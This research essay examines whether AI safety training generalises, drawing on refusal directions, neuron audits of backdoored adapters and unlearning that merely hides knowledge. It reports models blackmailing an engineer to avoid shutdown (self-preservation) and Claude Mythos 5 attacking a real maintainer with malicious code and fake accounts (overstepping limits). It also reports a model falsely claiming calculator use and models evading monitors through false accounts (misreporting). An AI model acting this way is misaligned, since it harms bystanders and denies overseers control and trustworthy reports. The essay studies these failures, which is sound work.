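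Yet steering along the different directions had much the same effect. In each case, making the model refuse more also made it refuse requests it should answer, and the trade-off was the same. According to the study, all the categories share a core of refusal features, while the features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal. So the 11 directions are poor evidence for 11 independent detectors. They may differ partly because some refusals say "I can't help with that" and others ask for more detail.

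Recognising a harm and refusing to help with it also seem to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

A model that complies with a harmful request may therefore have detected the harm. Its answer alone can't show whether the detectors activated, and neither can tests of how safety training holds up in new situations. Researchers could test the lookup-table reading directly by leaving one kind of harm out of fine-tuning and checking whether the general harmfulness signal still appears for that kind. The studies of refusal directions instead compared kinds of requests that the models had presumably seen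 in training.

### Declining to answer by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku handles factual questions in almost the opposite way, declining to answer unless an internal signal indicates that it has the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found this by asking about an unknown person, Michael Batkin. When they had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they put the same question to it in its role as an assistant, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

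The assistant's reply depends on a group of "can't answer" features. These are on by default because features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switch them on. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to become active whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" features. Features related to sports still make the model more likely to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

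When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers activate and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball".

Experiments supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features didn't make it decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

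The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

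Several of the features for known people and known answers were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. A made-up scale shows how weak recognition could cause the error. Suppose the default adds 3 points towards declining, and recognising a name subtracts up to 5. Jordan's name subtracts 5 and Batkin's subtracts nothing. Karpathy's might subtract 3.5, which is enough to turn off the default even though the model doesn't know which papers Karpathy wrote.

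Using a familiar name as a sign that the answer is known resembles the indirect heuristics in Llama3-8B, which respond to only one of the two numbers in a sum. This shortcut works most of the time because a familiar name usually goes with a known answer. A reliable check would have to depend on both the person and the question, since someone can know which sport Michael Jordan played without knowing his shoe size.

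What the model does by default, when no detector fires, also affects what happens outside the covered range. If a name matches nothing, the recognition features don't fire and the "can't answer" features stay on, which is safe. If the harm detectors don't fire on a harmful request, the model would comply. Equally narrow detectors can therefore fail in opposite ways on unfamiliar inputs.

Admitting ignorance is only one part of honesty. In another of the study's examples, Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. These examples show how particular false statements arose, but they don't identify a general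 honesty mechanism or a set of detectors that should have prevented them.

### What fine-tuning changes in existing neurons

Individual neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, so they offer another way to study safety training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. Without further training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

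Models contain neurons that can serve as detectors of harmful text, but a model may not rely on them when it refuses.

Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their base versions, neuron by neuron. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models a fault. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Others showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't mention that trait. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

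凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an audit that tested whether this reuse makes hidden behaviours easier to find. The researchers collected 68 adapters (small sets of weights added to a model), 58 of which carried a hidden behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each of these 58 three times with each set of tools, without knowing what the adapter had been trained to do.

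The auditor was right 40% of the time when it had only the model's output. This rose to 61% when it could also steer the model in the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well. One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

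The behaviour of the 2027 adapter clearly has a narrow trigger, but someone designed it that way. Adapters also change a model in a restricted way, so they are likely to reuse some existing neurons. Ordinary safety training is broader and may change more of a model's weights. The audit is good evidence that fine-tuning *can* attach a new behaviour to existing neurons, but only indirect evidence that refusals develop this way.

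### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, which would make refusing to share that knowledge unnecessary. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and the model picks A, B, C or D. Some models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

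A model can rank the right answer above three wrong ones without knowing enough to explain or apply it. But a model that had lost the knowledge completely should rank the right answer first only about a quarter of the time. The low scores on the usual test therefore greatly overstated how much most of these models had forgotten.

The researchers found two broad ways the knowledge stayed hidden. In some models, cybersecurity text disrupted the internal calculations, an effect Shone and Dunlap compare to a backdoor. These included the models that looked most successful on the usual test. In others, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and later layers suppressed it. This is similar to Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes with months, where the model often had the right sum internally but gave the wrong month.

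The disruption resembles a lookup table more closely than anything found for refusals. A trigger responds to one kind of text, and the protection depends on that trigger because the knowledge is still in the model. If the trigger doesn't respond to a text, the model should still be able to use that knowledge. This is an inference from the mechanism, and it doesn't apply equally to the models that suppress answers in their later layers.

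Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a Microsoft Research post, reports that models can pass standard unlearning tests and still reveal the information when the questions change. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the most successful tests recovered supposedly forgotten facts 84.3% of the time. These results show that the information remained available, but not what had been hiding it.

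Part of the reason may be that hiding knowledge takes smaller changes than removing it, and training that rewards only a lower test score does little to favour the larger change. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried to remove 18 ordinary facts from a model. For 15 of those facts, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. In some of the unlearned models, by contrast, a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons accounted for the suppression of several answers.

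Even when a fact has really been removed, a model may give a wrong answer instead of saying it is unsure. When the researchers disabled neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

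## Does safety training hold in situations unlike those it covered?

Safety training covers only a small sample of the situations a model will meet. As with sums, a situation can be unfamiliar in its combination of elements, its length or its content. If good behaviour depended on a lookup table, it would fail in situations the training didn't cover.

### From conversations to agents

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email account or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in training. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools.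 That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but it didn't carry over to agents.

The researchers propose that where safety training gives too little coverage, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. They had also considered whether safety training or training for other skills accidentally encouraged blackmail, but further training against harmful behaviour reduced the problem, which would be unexpected under either explanation. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved worse when the prompt called it by a name other than Claude. A general judgement about sabotage shouldn't depend on the name, so some of the model's good behaviour seems tied to the character it had in training.

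The model improved faster on the agent tests when the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to existing training conversations. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use for those requests. Because the researchers made both changes together, it isn't clear which one mattered.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of what it will do as an agent, and that alignment training focused on plain chat models has the same weakness. It remains unclear how much a model's answers usually differ from its actions.

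### Do reasons generalise better than examples?

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
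| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

These results are hard to explain with narrow detectors. Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests improved the model only slightly, although a lookup table with even moderately wide cells should then have covered the tests. Training on the advice conversations worked far better, even though they looked much less like the tests because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

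It's less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the responses that discussed ethics may also have been better in other ways. For the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

One of Anthropic's released models does look more like a lookup table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

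In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether reasons affect generalisation. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured more pro-American positions on political questions. Because both copies were trained on the same cheese examples, the difference must have come from the explanations.

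The same method was applied to two larger models, using documents about why an AI shouldn't put its own survival ahead of its principles. The models then trained on short conversations that showed the intended behaviour. In the tests, the models worked as email agents and discovered from the messages that they might be replaced.

| Model | Misconduct before | After conversations with written reasoning | After documents, then conversations |
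|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The training conversations had a single exchange and no tools, while the tests involved long texts, tools and a threat that nobody stated directly. Good behaviour therefore carried over to longer and very different situations, although the experiment can't show how much harder the length alone made the tests.

Enough examples can make up for missing explanations, at least on these tests. With up to 80,000 training conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct whether or not it was trained on the documents first. A lookup table would also improve with denser coverage, so this result is less of a problem for the lookup account than the advice experiment is.

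The researchers also compared explaining the rules with making them more detailed. Starting from the same five rules, they wrote one version that explained each rule and another of equal length that split each into many smaller rules. Both versions reduced misconduct, but they differed more in how often the models twisted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, that rate fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the explanations.

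A model might not need to store the rules. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to reason about the principles in their prompt. These models followed new principles better than models that were only given the principles as instructions, even in finance and medicine, which the training hadn't covered. This reasoning is closer to a general procedure, since it takes the rules as input, much as column addition takes digits.

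### Languages with little data

If a model refuses harmful requests less often in a language with little training text than in English, there could be two causes. Its detectors might respond to harmful requests only in the languages of its safety training, or it might not understand the requests well enough to recognise the harm. Models did much worse on date questions in Hausa than in English, so poor understanding is a real possibility.

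To separate the two, researchers could check that the model can explain a harmful request in the second language, then test whether it refuses. They could also compare the internal signal for harmfulness between the two languages. If the model understands the request but the signal is missing, the detectors are too narrow. If the signal is present and the model still complies, the failure comes after detection.

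### When narrow training spreads

Bad behaviour can generalise too. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively outside coding. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to cause this, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

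When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the purpose the examples implied as well as on the code.

Training a model on insecure code also changed its behaviour outside code, a result known as emergent misalignment. This is good evidence against the model having a separate mechanism for each kind of situation. If it did, the training should have changed only its code. The result is compatible with narrow detectors that feed a shared signal, because a change to the shared part would affect many kinds of behaviour at once.

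Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, when the models had nearly finished learning the coding task, so it came from training past that point.

Researchers disagree about why misalignment spreads beyond the training examples. Nadaf proposes that the model already has a general representation of what kind of person is speaking, and that the bad examples shift it. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the model's activity differed. The difference lay along similar directions for four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to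 zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the activity of a model that had not been trained on bad examples made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may partly explain why the misbehaviour did not spread. Nadaf tested only one model, in which training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the educational version. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can produce broad misbehaviour, but it does less to explain Betley and colleagues' central comparison.

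Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is mostly local and that the models don't take on a new persona. They tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity for each prompt lay from its average activity for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts produced less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another form, such as turning medical advice into code, also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

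*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from fine-tuning was uneven across questions, and that a model's activity beforehand partly predicted where it would occur. The reported correlation probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because the paper averaged answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

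Both explanations could be partly right. Fine-tuning might shift a shared representation and still affect nearby prompts most. A gradual decline with distance fits neither a strict lookup table nor a general rule, and looks more like tiling with very wide ranges. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question unresolved and notes that the training data also affect how models misbehave. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things.

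### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of failure has occurred. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

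During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of a model's record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, made its wording neutral, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. The researchers then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the attack.

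With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. When it continued the task instead of answering, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Only an added section that explicitly told it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this mismatch between answer and action depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear mismatch.

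The researchers also ran 100 different simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement.

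### Why did it keep attacking?

It may be that nothing in Mythos 5 detected the harm while it was working on the task. In the runs where models attacked, they mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. A direct question about harm brings up the subject, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had considered it earlier. The written reasoning may also leave things out, and the investigation relied on that reasoning and the models' answers rather than on measurements of their internal activity.

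Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have recognised the harm without that judgement affecting what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't check this because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

The investigators lean towards a third explanation, in which the drive to complete the task distorted the model's reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, although many real developers keep such files. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also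 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued the task.

The one-sidedness is suggestive but not conclusive, because the maintainer was real and arguments for that were much more likely to be valid. A fairer test would include cases where the target is simulated, to check whether the model makes equally bad arguments that it is real.

Finally, Mythos 5 may have believed that everything was part of the exercise. That was a reasonable starting assumption, since the network it had to attack was simulated. But this explanation alone is hard to reconcile with the runs in which the model, given the same summary, answered when asked that a real person would be harmed. It works only if the model held one belief when answering questions and another when acting.

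The effect of the explicit instruction fits several of these accounts. A narrow detector could recognise an order not to attack because it is a familiar cue, whereas "this person is unconnected to the exercise" requires the model to infer that it should stop. But the order also changes the task, so a model optimising only for task completion might follow it too.

### Lookup failure or wrong goal?

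In a lookup failure, the model continues with a harmful action only because it doesn't recognise the situation as one where it should stop. A model with a wrong goal recognises the situation and continues anyway, or reasons its way out of recognising it, because the harmful action serves that goal.

Attacking only when it is useful is consistent with both explanations, because even a model that failed to notice the harm would have no reason to attack a stranger unless it helped with the task. A more informative test keeps the evidence about the stranger the same and changes only whether an attack would help. In one version, attacking is the only way forward. In the other, a permitted route is just as easy. If the model calls the stranger simulated equally often in both versions, it is probably misreading the evidence. If it does so more often when it needs the attack, its goal is influencing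 its judgement.

Researchers could combine this with a measurement of the model's internal harmfulness signal as it acts. The predictions below are inferences from the four explanations, and AISI's experiments did not test them in this form.

| Explanation | Harm signal when the model acts | Judgement of whether the target is real | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector fired | Absent | The same whether or not an attack helps | More varied training situations |
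| Judgement not connected to action | Present, with little effect on later steps | The same | Training on tasks where the model has to act on its judgement |
| Pursuit of the task | Present, or suppressed as the task goes on | More often "simulated" when an attack helps | Changing what training rewards |
| Mistaken for a simulation | Weak until the model accepts that the target is real | The same | Training to be cautious when unsure what is real |

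Researchers could get stronger evidence by strengthening the harmfulness signal just before the attack. If the model then stopped, that would point to a missing detector. If it continued but openly acknowledged the harm, the more likely problem would be the link between that signal and the model's actions. If it made new excuses for continuing, that would suggest a wrong goal.

Lookup failures and wrong goals need different remedies because training examples that fix a lookup failure may only hide a wrong goal. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their tests lowered the measured rate of misconduct but did not improve other measures of misbehaviour, which made the remaining problems harder to detect. If training rewards a model for completing tasks by any available route, more examples about software maintainers might teach it to leave maintainers alone without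 changing how it treats other bystanders. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they describe their evidence as indirect.

Monitoring also has to differ between a model that never considers how its actions affect outsiders and one that considers the effects but wrongly concludes they are harmless. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can look for the first failure, but the second is harder to detect. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because the model's false account of the situation made its actions look acceptable.
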